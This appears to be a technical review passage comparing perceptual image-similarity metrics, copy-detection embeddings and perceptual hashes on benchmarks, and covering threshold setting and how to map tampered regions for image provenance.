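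DreamSim combines embeddings from several general-purpose networks and fine-tunes them on these judgements. *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, an MIT thesis on DreamSim, found that the metric depends heavily on foreground objects and meaning but is also sensitive to colour and layout. Combining networks may not be essential, since single CLIP networks tuned on NIGHTS did as well as the best DreamSim model in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), which mainly concerns variants that resist attack.

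### Which metric agrees best with people now

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) compared LPIPS and DreamSim with a new metric, TPIPS. TPIPS is a fine-tuned vision-language model, which processes both images and text, so a user can ask it to compare two images only by colour or only by pose. For the comparison below, the researchers asked it for overall similarity.

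| Metric | BAPPS (distorted patches) | NIGHTS (generated images) | Wang and colleagues' own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4% | 76.4% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
| TPIPS | 67.3% | 94.0% | 66.5% |

Each metric scored highest on the dataset made for training it, although LPIPS's lead on BAPPS is within the margin of error. Scores on NIGHTS can approach 100% because its judgements are nearly unanimous, while people often disagree about BAPPS patches.

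DreamSim is the best established choice for comparing whole pictures that differ in content or layout. No metric clearly leads for fine distortions. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) presents a model of human observers that agreed with people on 68.8% of BAPPS judgements. It did better there than all the metrics it was compared with, but worse than DreamSim on NIGHTS.

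A single overall score also doesn't show in what way two images are alike. When Wang and colleagues asked people which of three images differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting, two people agreed 67.5% of the time. LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time, DreamSim 50.5%, and the best version of TPIPS 64.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%.

### SSCD: training a network to recognise copies

None of these metrics was built to identify the source of a picture. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. A second photographer's picture of the same handshake, taken from a step to the left, would not be a copy of the press photograph, however similar it looked. The paper's network, SSCD, needs no human labels for training because software makes the copies.

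In each round, the software takes a batch of images and makes two randomly edited versions of each. The edits include crops, mirroring, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and strong blur, and sometimes rotation, added text, emoji or JPEG compression. In a small share of cases, the software blends two images or pastes a rectangle from one into the other. The mixed image represents a partial copy and counts as a match for both sources.

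The training combines two penalties. The first, a contrastive loss, is large when an edited version is not clearly closer to its partner than to everything else in the batch. For version *i* with partner *j*, it is:

loss = −log [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)], summed over every *k* in the batch except *i*,

where *s* is the cosine similarity divided by a constant called the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and a version has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 and 0.1 to two unrelated images. The loss is about 0.008, so training changes little. If the first unrelated image had a similarity of 0.75, the loss would be 0.47, and training would push the two apart. This happens even if both pictures show the same kind of thing, such as two different handshakes.

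The second penalty spreads the embeddings out. For each image, it is the negative logarithm of the distance to the nearest embedding from a different source. The penalty is 2.3 at a distance of 0.1 and zero at a distance of 1, so it mainly affects images that are too close together. Without it, some regions of the embedding space may be crowded and others sparse. A single match threshold would then work less well, because a distance that indicates a copy in one region may be typical of unrelated images in another.

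As Pizzi and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the second penalty, copy detection improved, but the network's features became worse for classifying photographs. Classification benefits when the embeddings of all dog photographs lie close together, whereas copy detection needs them far enough apart to distinguish one photograph from another. On DISC2021, a public benchmark with a million reference images, SSCD scored 48 percentage points higher than embeddings from SimCLR, the contrastive method on which it is based.

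SSCD can also correct for queries that resemble many unrelated pictures, such as a small object on a plain background. The correction measures the query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a separate background collection and subtracts a multiple of that average from every match score. This correction consistently improved accuracy, but it adds work and can make SSCD miss real copies of images that resemble the background collection.

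### DINOv2 and CLIP as distances

General-purpose embeddings are trained for other goals. CLIP learns to place an image close to text that describes it. "Two ministers shake hands in front of a crowd" fits the press photograph, the second photographer's picture and probably the face-swapped copy, so this training does little to separate them. DINOv2 learns from images alone to produce features useful for many tasks. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe both as capturing what an image means instead of which image it is. This helps when an edit heavily changes the geometry, but it risks matching different photographs of the same object.

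Even DINOv2 and CLIP capture different kinds of similarity. Wang and colleagues report a small test on 48 images that combined four objects, four backgrounds and three artistic styles. DINOv2 was better at finding images with the same object (13.5 out of 100, against CLIP's 9.4), and CLIP was better at finding images with the same style (13.1 against 6.8). The scores are low because neither network lets the user choose which aspect to compare.

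In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark on product photographs, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked the true original first for 86.4% of altered copies, and the small version of DINOv2 did so for 87.7%. But with thresholds set for one false match in 10 million pairs, OpenCLIP detected only 35.6% of the copies, compared with 61.2% for DINOv2 and 71.2% for SSCD. OpenCLIP probably places different but similar products close together, so separating them requires a stricter threshold, which also rejects many real copies.

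The expected confusion between different photographs of one product was rare. SSCD made this error most often, at a rate of 0.7% when the threshold let 1% of unrelated queries match. Recoloured or re-mounted versions of the same photograph matched the registered original much more often, in 139 of 216 tests with SSCD and 96 with DINOv2. SSCD is explicitly trained to ignore colour changes, which is a fault if a catalogue lists the red and blue versions of a product as separate items.

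The training goal thus determines which differences have little effect on each distance:

| Distance | Training goal | Differences with little effect |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Predict which distorted patch people find closer | Changes that leave the balance between channels intact |
| DISTS | Match quality ratings and tolerate resampled texture | The exact position of stones, leaves or grass |
| DreamSim | Predict which generated image people find closer | Changes away from the main objects |
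| SSCD | Link edited versions of one image | Crops, mirroring, recolouring, added text |
| CLIP | Match images with descriptions | Details that a caption would leave out |

### Comparing two images or searching millions

LPIPS suits cases where both images are available, such as checking how much compression has damaged a picture or, in research on attacks, limiting how visible a perturbation may be. It is impractical for searching a registry because it requires too much storage. For a 224×224-pixel image, AlexNet's five layers produce about 485,000 activations, while SSCD's public model produces an embedding of 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing 10 million references would take about 19 terabytes for LPIPS and 20 gigabytes for SSCD.

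Like storage, cropping is an obstacle to using LPIPS, which compares images position by position. A cropped copy has different content from the original at almost every position, so software would have to align it with each candidate before comparing them. SSCD avoids this step by summarising the whole image in one list of numbers.

A distance trained on human judgements can still be used for search. DreamSim is trained this way and produces one embedding per image, which a service could store and index. Wang and colleagues built two forms of TPIPS to test how much embedding images separately reduces accuracy. One form processes both images together and agreed with people on 64.7% of the odd-one-out judgements. The other, which can search a large collection because it embeds each image separately, agreed only slightly less often, on 64.1%.

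### Does an LPIPS below 0.2 mean "similar"?

Zhang and colleagues' paper gives no LPIPS distance below which two images count as similar, although 0.2 is a common rule of thumb. Their training method could not have produced such a cut-off. People chose the closer of two patches, so the data determine only which of two distances should be smaller. Doubling every channel weight would quadruple every distance but leave the rankings unchanged. The AlexNet and VGG versions also have different layers and weights, so 0.2 may not mean the same thing in both.

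Measurements show that an LPIPS cut-off of 0.2 is too lenient for detecting visible damage. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 settings of invisible image watermarks, and all had an average LPIPS below 0.07. For video, they raised the strength of one watermark, Video Seal, from 0.2 to 1.1. VMAF, a standard measure of video quality, fell from 94.0 to 54.6, but LPIPS rose only from 0.0035 to 0.078. The cut-off would have accepted both versions.

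Averaging over positions also hides local changes. The swapped face in the press photograph covers about 3% of the frame, so even if every position inside it had a distance of 1 and all the others had 0, the average would be about 0.03. The harmless cropped copy, stretched back to full size without alignment, could easily exceed 0.2. The rule would then accept the forgery and reject the crop.

A cut-off can still be useful within one project if the network, image size and alignment stay fixed. *Event ActivityNet* (2026) uses an LPIPS cut-off of 0.30 to flag poorly reconstructed videos. The dataset contains simulated recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness. It keeps all 3,263 videos whatever their score, and the paper reports how many videos neighbouring cut-offs would flag. For a decision with consequences, a service would need to set the cut-off from the errors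 on pairs of its own images that people had already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable.

Embeddings have the same problem. To remove near-copies from their test data, Kazempourradi and colleagues used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.80 for SSCD but 0.95 for the larger DINOv2. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on training data for vision-language models, used 0.95 after manual tuning. Charts with the same template but different numbers still scored just above that threshold, and matching hand drawings scored just below it. *MONET* also shows SSCD falsely matching images built on a shared template.

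The right threshold also depends on what counts as a copy. When Kazempourradi and colleagues left the near-copies in their product catalogue and counted them as different items, they needed a much stricter threshold to keep false matches at one in 10 million pairs. SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 21.7% with the same network and altered copies.

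## Recognising an image after ordinary edits

Most copies that a service has to recognise come from ordinary edits, such as compressing, cropping or adding a caption. Kazempourradi and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark tests hashes and learned distances on such edits, all at the same false-match rate. Earlier copy-detection benchmarks ranked methods without fixing that rate, so they could not show which method would work best in a service that can tolerate very few false matches.

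### How the benchmark works

The full benchmark applies 79 transformations to images, audio and video. Its image track uses 35 of them to test 21 methods, from the average hash to SSCD. The images come from Amazon Berkeley Objects, a public collection of product photographs from marketplace listings. The registry holds 98,985 of these photographs, of which 5,000 are registered originals and 93,985 show other products and serve as distractors.

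The researchers measured detection with 72,000 queries, made up of 2,000 registered originals and 35 edited versions of each. The mildest edits include JPEG compression at quality 75, and the harshest include a crop that keeps 30% of each side. Others rotate the image, add text or emoji, place it in a screenshot, or simulate photographing it again. The learned methods received each whole image, resized to a square, because the usual centre crop would have removed part of the picture.

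To measure false matches, the researchers applied the same edits to 1,514 photographs of unregistered products. They used about half to set the thresholds and the rest to check them. When they set the thresholds to let 1% of unrelated queries match, between 0.2% and 1.3% of the held-out queries matched, depending on the method.

The main comparison uses a stricter standard of one false match per 10 million image pairs. With 98,985 references, this allows about one false match per hundred unrelated queries. The researchers ran the image track twice on different machines and got the same rates.

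| Method | Output | Original ranked first | Detected at one false match in 10 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 256 numbers | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 512 numbers | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 768 numbers | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| PDQ with flips and quarter-turns | 256 bits | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| Keyed projection of DINOv2 | 256 bits | 83.2% | 51.9% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| pHash | 64 bits | 56.3% | 37.3% |
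| OpenCLIP | 512 numbers | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| DINOHash | 96 bits | 76.9% | 23.7% |
| Average hash | 64 bits | 50.3% | 0% |

The ISC21 winner is a network from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a copy-detection competition. Like SSCD, it was trained on edited copies. DINOv2-B is a larger version of the network used for the keyed projection. The smaller version detected 61.2%, 10 percentage points less than SSCD (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.5).

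These percentages depend on the mix of edits, because the benchmark gives every edit the same weight however common it is in practice. The unedited image and mild edits such as compression, resizing and colour changes make up a little under half of the 36 versions. PDQ's detection rate, 49.5% on this benchmark, would therefore be much higher on a platform where people mainly recompress pictures, and much lower on one where they mainly post screenshots.

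### Which edits defeat which methods

Nearly every method ranked the original first after nearly all compression, resizing and changes to colour or brightness, so these edits give little reason to use a neural network. One exception was the ISCC Image-Code, a hash from an ISO standard for identifying content. It ranked the original first for only 52% of images with added noise, compared with 100% for PDQ.

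The learned distances handled cropping much better than the hash-based ones. When a crop kept the middle 70% of each side, as in the cropped copy of the handshake photograph, SSCD ranked the original first for 98% of images and the smaller DINOv2 for 91%. The ISCC code did so for 12%, and PDQ for none.

PDQ fails here because it is sensitive to shifts. Stretching the cropped picture back to full size moves content near the edges by up to 15% of the width, which is half a cycle at about frequency 7. Most of PDQ's 256 coefficients involve at least one frequency that high, so many of its bits become nearly random.

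A rotation of 15 degrees also reduced PDQ's score to 0%. The rotation moves the midpoint of each edge of a square image by about 13% of the width, nearly as far as the crop does. Mirroring and quarter-turns are easier to handle, because a service can compare all eight orientations of the PDQ hash. This comparison raised PDQ's detection rate by 5.1 percentage points without reducing its precision. The gain was close to the maximum possible, since only two of the 36 versions are mirrored or quarter-turned.

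Every hash except the ISCC code failed when a 25% border was added. The ISCC code ranked the original first every time because it trims uniform borders before computing anything. No such step exists for an arbitrary crop, because the removed content is gone and the software cannot determine how much of the picture remains.

Every method did worst on images pasted into other images. When the researchers placed the original at half size on another photograph, the ISC21 winner ranked the original first in 58% of cases. For images inside a screenshot, the best result was 18%. No hash matched any image of either kind. An image at half size fills about a quarter of the frame, so a hash or embedding of the whole frame mostly describes the surrounding picture.

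Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021), in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, observe that screenshots have become a common way to share media on phones, and that they often show the original image in a small region among buttons and comments.

### Why ranking first is not enough

OpenCLIP ranked the original first far more often than PDQ, yet detected fewer copies, probably because it places similar products close together.

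Suppose a cropped photograph of a lamp has a similarity of 0.90 to its original and 0.85 to the next closest reference, so the original ranks first. But if two different white mugs in the catalogue have a similarity of 0.94, the threshold has to be above 0.94 to avoid matching them, and the system then rejects the lamp's correct match.

PDQ's detection rate was 8 percentage points below the share of copies for which it ranked the original first, compared with gaps of 22 points for SSCD, 51 for OpenCLIP and 53 for DINOHash. PDQ tends to give a copy either almost the same hash as the original or one that looks unrelated, so most of the copies it ranks correctly are close enough to pass a strict threshold.

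The same effect appears when DINOv2's embedding is converted to a hash. The keyed projection ranked the original first for 83.2% of queries, compared with 62.3% for PDQ with flips and quarter-turns, because it handles crops and other rotations. But at the strict threshold it detected slightly fewer copies than PDQ, although both codes have 256 bits.

Short codes are also harder to tune, because a distance threshold can only move in whole bits. Raising the permitted distance from 8 to 9 bits multiplies the false-match rate by about 6.4 for ideal 64-bit codes, while raising it from 80 to 81 bits multiplies the rate by only about 2.2 for ideal 256-bit codes. A short code may therefore have to use a much stricter threshold than the target requires. When the researchers allowed 1% of unrelated queries to match, DINOHash's threshold matched only 0.2% of the held-out queries and pHash's only 0.3%.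 Tightening the target to one in 10 million pairs left both methods' detection rates unchanged, because their thresholds were already strict enough to meet it.

A distance threshold cannot go below zero, and the 64-bit pHash was close to that limit. When the images were repeatedly resampled, the 95% interval for pHash's detection rate ran from 0% to 38%, because some samples had no usable threshold. At one false match in 100 million pairs, pHash has no usable threshold, while SSCD still detected 69.7% of copies and the smaller DINOv2 detected 57.1%.

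Despite its 256 bits, Blockhash had no usable threshold even at one in 10 million, which fits the wide spread of distances McKeown and Buchanan measured for it.

DINOHash's low score is harder to explain. In their statistical test, Singhi and colleagues assume that for unrelated images, each of its 96 bits is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that were true, DINOHash could allow up to 22 differing bits in a match and still keep false matches below one in 10 million pairs. Product photographs probably violate that assumption for DINOHash, as they do for pHash.

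### Near-copies in the registry

The largest effect in the image track came from repeated designs in the catalogue, such as the same artwork on several phone cases. Before scoring, Kazempourradi and colleagues looked for such near-copies with PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2-B, and treated a pair as copies if any of the three scored it above a fixed limit. This removed 6,015 distractors and 486 of the unregistered photographs.

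They then repeated the evaluation with a weaker rule, which required two of the three methods to agree, and with no clean-up. The table gives detection rates at one false match in 10 million pairs.

| Method | Any one method flags a copy | Two of three must agree | No clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
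| PDQ with flips and quarter-turns | 54.6% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 35.6% | 34.4% | 17.0% |

Without clean-up, every method detected fewer than a quarter of the copies, and the differences between methods almost disappeared. The methods still ranked the originals first about as often as before, but the stricter thresholds rejected most edited copies.

The middle column shows that SSCD's place in the main ranking depends on the rule used to remove images. Under the weaker rule, SSCD fell by 20 percentage points, which put it behind DINOv2-B and even behind PDQ with flips and quarter-turns. SSCD was one of the three methods used to choose which images to remove, so the stronger rule removed many of the pictures that SSCD was most likely to match. Removing them is correct if they really are copies, and many probably are, but SSCD's lead over DINOv2-B depends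 on how the registry defines a copy. The ISC21 winner came first under both rules and was not used to choose which images to remove.

SSCD matched recoloured and re-mounted versions of registered photographs in 139 of the 216 tests, while the hashes PDQ and pHash did so in only 31 and 3. Both hashes discard colour, but a red phone case and a blue one usually differ in brightness too, and re-mounting moves the product within the frame. The hashes are sensitive to small shifts, which makes them worse at matching cropped copies but probably helps them distinguish these variants.

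Such matches are useful in a search for every use of an artwork, but a provenance service has to find the one photograph whose record someone signed. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that provenance services treat a match as a pointer to candidate records, and group the variants of a design under one registry entry if they only need to identify the artwork.

### A second check of the geometry

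The researchers tested whether they could remove false matches by comparing the query with the best candidate in more detail, using two standard techniques, SIFT and RANSAC. SIFT finds distinctive points in each image, such as corners, and describes the pattern around each one. RANSAC then looks for a single geometric transformation that lines up as many of the matching points as possible. Two versions of one photograph should have many more points that line up than two unrelated photographs.

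The system accepted a match only if the candidate passed the retrieval threshold and enough points lined up. These are some of the results for the smaller DINOv2, with false matches counted among 26,820 held-out unrelated queries:

| Retrieval threshold | Points that must line up | Copies detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million pairs | No check | 61.2% | 180 |
| 1% of queries | 9 | 60.9% | 124 |
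| 1% of queries | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| 1% of queries | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| One in 10,000 pairs | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| One in 10,000 pairs | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |

The researchers had hoped to catch more copies by loosening the first threshold and using the second check to discard the extra false matches, but this failed. The looser threshold raised detection to 79.3%, but one in six unrelated queries then matched something. Bringing false matches back to the original level required hundreds of points to line up, and in few edited copies did that many line up.

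A mild check requiring 12 points removed about four in ten false matches and lowered detection by less than one percentage point. The remaining false matches were mostly near-copies of registered designs, which line up geometrically because they contain the same artwork.

The experiment also applied the second check only to the highest-ranked candidate, so the check could not recognise a copy whose original ranked second or lower, as happened with most screenshots. The experiment's results may be worse than they would be for news or holiday photographs, which contain fewer near-copies than a shop's catalogue.

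### DISC21 and the Image Similarity Challenge

DISC21, the public benchmark on which Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD, can be used to check whether these findings hold for other photographs. Researchers at Facebook and two universities built it for the 2021 challenge. Its reference images come mostly from Flickr, and it includes another million images for training. Each of its two main query sets contains 10,000 edited copies of references and 40,000 distractors with no original in the registry.

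Douze and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of the edits in DISC21 until existing methods scored between 10% and 40%, so that the dataset would stay useful for years. Scores on DISC21 are therefore well below what the same methods would achieve on typical uploads. Software produced about 60% of the edits, usually by applying several changes in a row, and 11 people made the rest in an image editor, spending about three minutes on each.

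The dataset's main measure is micro average precision, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The evaluator puts the proposed matches for all queries into one list, sorted by score. At each correct match, it calculates the precision, the share of matches so far that are correct. The final score is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of true copies. If there are two true copies and the list reads correct, wrong, correct, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the final score is 0.83. Using one list for all queries rewards methods whose scores are comparable across queries, which they must be if a single match threshold is to work for all of them.

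The score does not hold for a larger registry. Douze and colleagues give the example of a system that finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and makes 1,500 false matches, for a precision of 80%. If the registry grew from one million to 10 million images, and none of the added images were originals of the queries, the false matches would grow to about 15,000. The system would still find 6,000 copies, but its precision would fall to 29%.

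*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) analyses the results of the challenge, which had more than 200 participants in its final phase. As in the product benchmark, severe cropping and pasting an image onto an unrelated picture were the hardest edits, while other geometric changes generally had mild effects. Each additional edit did more damage than the one before it. Some entries failed on rotations or vertical flips, probably because their developers had left these out of training. Many false matches were pairs of images showing the same object or face from slightly different viewpoints.

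The challenge had two tracks. One limited each image's summary to 256 numbers, and the other, open track allowed any technique, including comparing images region by region. The best entry in the open track found the original half of the time when only 6% to 12% of its area remained. It found the original 80% of the time when the original covered less than 20% of another picture. So the failure on pasted images comes from describing the whole frame with one code, and is not inherent to copy detection. A service can reduce it by storing and comparing regions, which takes more storage and computation.

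Kazempourradi and colleagues also ran their methods on a part of DISC21 with 25,000 references. The table compares micro average precision on the two collections.

| Method | Product photographs | DISC21 subset |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 0.815 | 0.917 |
| SSCD | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.703 | 0.460 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.657 | 0.234 |
| DINOHash | 0.533 | 0.212 |
| PDQ | 0.520 | 0.295 |
| pHash | 0.469 | 0.240 |

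The ISC21 winner and SSCD lead on both collections, but by much more on DISC21. Both networks were trained on DISC21's training images, and their training included edits made with the same software as many of the test edits. Published DISC21 scores therefore exaggerate their advantage on other material. PDQ overtakes OpenCLIP on DISC21, so general-purpose embeddings don't reliably beat a good hash, even on a measure without a fixed threshold.

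Researchers still use DISC21, but not always its final test set. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) explains that more papers report results on part of the development set because the challenge allowed unlimited evaluations on it. Developers can tune a method to images they evaluate it on repeatedly, so those scores may be somewhat optimistic.

### Do the findings hold elsewhere?

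Researchers at EPFL and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse carried out an independent comparison with different images and mostly different networks. Vallez, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2022), in *Needle In A Haystack, Fast*, applied 58 alterations to ordinary photographs and tested 16 methods. They measured the area under a curve of detection against false matches, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are some results for the strongest version of each edit:

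| Edit | pHash | EfficientNet (trained to classify) | SimCLR v2 (contrastive training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Added text | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Crop | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The results follow the same pattern as the product benchmark. Hashes were nearly perfect on compression and noise but no better than guessing on strong crops and rotations. The network with contrastive training, the method SSCD builds on, did best overall. A "crop-resistant" hash, which divides an image into segments and hashes each one, scored only 0.53 on the strongest crop and took about 200 times as long as the fastest hash.

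Vallez and colleagues also enlarged the database from 250 to 25,000 images. EfficientNet's overall score fell from 0.988 to 0.873, putting it behind pHash, whose score fell only from 0.929 to 0.912. This supports the explanation for OpenCLIP's low detection rate, since a larger collection contains more images that resemble a query without being copies of it.

De Geest, De Smet and colleagues found a similar result when they compared CLIP with pHash directly in *Perceptual Hashing Using Pretrained Vision Transformers*. They searched for altered images among 50,000 pictures from DISC21. On the same kind of scale, pHash scored 0.999 for blur, compression, reduced colour and resizing, while CLIP scored between 0.946 and 0.982. CLIP was far better on rotated images. Its false matches often resembled the query, so a human reviewer would have to look at them more closely than at pHash's, which looked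 unrelated to the query and could be dismissed at a glance.

Hashes handle scanned documents less well than the results on compression and noise would suggest. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used document-image collection, reports that two scans of the same page often have different perceptual hashes. Scanning adds slight geometric distortion as well as noise, and a page of text has little of the large-scale variation in brightness that hashes rely on. The audit instead used a search that needed little computation to find candidate pairs, then matched local points between the two pages.

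Thresholds transfer less well from one kind of image to another than the ranking of edits does. Vallez and colleagues set each method's threshold to give about 0.5% false positives on photographs, then applied it to 43,660 internet memes. The rate rose to 0.9% for pHash, 6.4% for the average hash and 13% for an earlier SimCLR network. With SIFT, the researchers counted a single shared point as a match, and the rate rose to 55%, probably because different memes contain the same letters in the same typeface.

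## Telling a harmful change from a harmless one

A distance measures how much an image has changed, which is a poor guide to whether the change misleads anyone. The cropped copy of the handshake photograph has lost about half of its area but still shows the same event, while the face-swapped copy differs in only 3% of the frame and shows a meeting that never happened. Changing one word on a banner could affect even less of a picture and reverse its meaning. *Image Authentication Using Self-Supervised* gives a real example, a photograph of George W. Bush at a school reading in Houston in 2002 that was doctored to show him holding the book upside down. A forger could do this by rotating only the book.

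Researchers usually classify a change by whether it alters the image's meaning. In *Robust Image Deepfake Detection with Perceptual Hashing*, Lu and Lin (2024) count an image as fake after a face swap, but as still authentic after compression, blurring or sharpening. In *Robust Image Hashing Scheme Using Laplacian Pyramids*, Hamid, Ahmed and Ahmad want a hash to withstand non-malicious changes and still detect minute tampering. These two requirements conflict when a system computes only one distance for the whole image.

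### Why one threshold cannot separate them

Brightening every pixel of a press photograph by 20 on the scale from 0 to 255 gives an average pixel difference of 20. Pasting in another person's face gives an average difference of only 3 if it changes 3% of the pixels by 100 each. A service that sets its threshold high enough to accept the brightened copy will therefore also accept the face swap.

A better distance has the same problem with other edits. Uniform brightening does not affect a PDQ hash, but in McKeown and Buchanan's tests a mild crop changed about a third of its bits. A watermark in one corner, which is a local change like the face swap, changed about a tenth.

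In *Deep Image Comparator*, Black, Bui and colleagues found the same pattern with real forgeries. They used PSBattles, a collection of photographs that members of a Reddit forum had altered in Photoshop, and searched for the originals among two million other pictures. A standard network trained to classify photographs ranked the original first for 88% of the manipulated pictures, but for only 22% of harmlessly altered ones. For pHash, the figures were 37% and 32%. Many of the harmless changes, which included heavy noise and blur, were more severe than those from ordinary sharing. But none changed what the picture conveyed, and they moved the classifier's embedding further than the forgeries did.

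### Partial edits in the October 2026 benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested forgeries in which they knew exactly which pixels had changed. They made 6,000 edited images from 500 registered product photographs, altering one irregular patch in each that covered 1%, 3%, 10% or 25% of the frame. In some images they changed the patch's hue or filled it with part of another photograph, part of the same photograph, or a flat label with new text. In others they used inpainting, which removes what was there and fills the gap to match its surroundings, with either a traditional algorithm or a neural network. They then compressed or downscaled some of the images, or cropped them to 90% of each side.

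SSCD ranked the true original first for 97.9% of the edited images, the smaller DINOv2 for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and the ISCC code for 50.2%. A distance that tolerates changes therefore finds the source of a forgery almost as reliably as the source of a harmless copy.

Match scores are no better at detecting tampering. With the threshold set to let 1% of unrelated queries match, SSCD still matched 99% of images with the smallest edits, so a service relying on the score would not flag them. When edits covered a quarter of the frame, only 33% matched. But a low score doesn't prove tampering, because a heavy crop or an unrelated picture also produces one.

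### Retrieve, align and map

The usual solution has two steps. Software first uses a tolerant distance to retrieve the original, then lines up the two images and measures their differences point by point. This produces a map of the edit instead of a single number.

Kazempourradi and colleagues again used SIFT and RANSAC to line up the images, and this worked for 95.6% of the edits. DISK and LightGlue, a newer pair of learned methods, worked for 99.0%.

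The researchers then compared six kinds of map, using two measures of accuracy. The first is the area under the curve (AUC), which Vallez and colleagues also used. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edited pixel has a higher value in the map than a randomly chosen unedited one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a service needs one to decide which pixels to mark.

The second measure, F1, scores that decision. Precision is the share of marked pixels that someone really edited, and recall is the share of edited pixels that the map marks. F1 combines them:

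F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, of which 3,000 belong to a swapped face. A map marks 2,250 of these and 970 others by mistake. Its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.72.

The researchers set each map's threshold so that the map marked 1% of the pixels in unedited originals after the same compression, downscaling or cropping. They set thresholds on half of the photographs and tested on the other half. The table gives the results with SIFT alignment. The last column shows the F1 each map could have reached if the researchers had known which pixels were edited when they chose its threshold.

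| Map | AUC | F1 | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference, slightly blurred | 0.944 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Combination of the five other maps | 0.967 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS | 0.975 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| SSIM | 0.927 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2, compared patch by patch | 0.958 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| PDQ, compared tile by tile | 0.866 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Small edits lower these F1 scores. If a map marks 1% of the unedited pixels and an edit covers only 1% of the frame, about half of the marked pixels are wrong even when the map finds the whole edit. Its F1 cannot exceed 0.67. For an edit covering a quarter of the frame, the limit is 0.99.

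The simplest map, pixel-by-pixel distance, had the best F1, although it is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Once the images line up and blurring has smoothed out the compression noise, most of the remaining difference is the edit. LPIPS had the highest AUC, so it was best at ranking edited pixels above unedited ones. Its F1 may be lower because each value in the network's deeper layers summarises a larger area, so the map can spill over the edge of the edit.

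The combined map performed best on the 90% crop, where alignment mattered most. Its F1 on cropped images was 0.74 with LightGlue and 0.62 with SIFT.

#### Why hashing each tile fails

Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to locate edits by dividing each image into an 8×8 grid and comparing the PDQ hashes of corresponding tiles. A service could make this comparison without keeping its originals, by storing only their tile hashes. But the resulting map of edits was almost useless at the preset threshold, because JPEG compression alone flips many bits in the tile hashes.

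A small tile often contains only plain background or a smooth surface, and PDQ hashes are unreliable for images with so little structure. An unedited tile can be about as far from its original as an unrelated tile. The threshold has to exceed these distances to mark only 1% of unedited pixels, so the map misses almost every real edit. The tiles are also coarse, since each covers 1.6% of the frame and the smallest edits cover only 1%.

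#### Which edits the maps miss

With the pixel-difference map, labels with new text were easiest to locate (F1 0.93), followed by hue changes (0.84). Neural inpainting was hardest (0.56), because filling a plain background convincingly changes few pixels. This is a serious weakness for news photographs, where removing a person or a weapon may matter more than any recolouring. The high score for text may not hold for careful forgeries, because a flat label replaces everything beneath it, while a careful forger would change one word in the same typeface and leave the background alone.

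#### End-to-end results

All the map results so far assume that the service has already found the right original. Kazempourradi and colleagues also counted an edit as a complete failure if the retrieval method did not rank its original first. This is how the pixel-difference map then performed on the 3,000 test images:

| Retrieval method | Original ranked first | F1 including retrieval |
|---|---|---|
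| Correct original supplied | – | 0.75 |
| SSCD | 97.6% | 0.73 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 92.7% | 0.69 |
| PDQ | 70.7% | 0.53 |
| ISCC code | 49.3% | 0.35 |

Retrieval with a learned distance reduces accuracy only slightly. But these figures come from accepting the top-ranked image whatever its score, and a match threshold would reject many of the largest edits, so the map would never show them.

### Comparators that ignore harmless changes

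A pixel-difference map marks every difference that remains after alignment, including heavy noise or a change of brightness. Black and colleagues trained a network to ignore such differences and highlight only editorial changes, their term for alterations to what a picture shows. Their comparator takes a query and a candidate original and works in four steps:

1. Estimate how far each point in the query has moved from its position in the original.
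2. Warp the query to undo that movement.
3. Extract features from both images with the same network and combine them.
4. Produce a 7×7 heatmap of the edit and a verdict: harmless change, manipulation or different picture.

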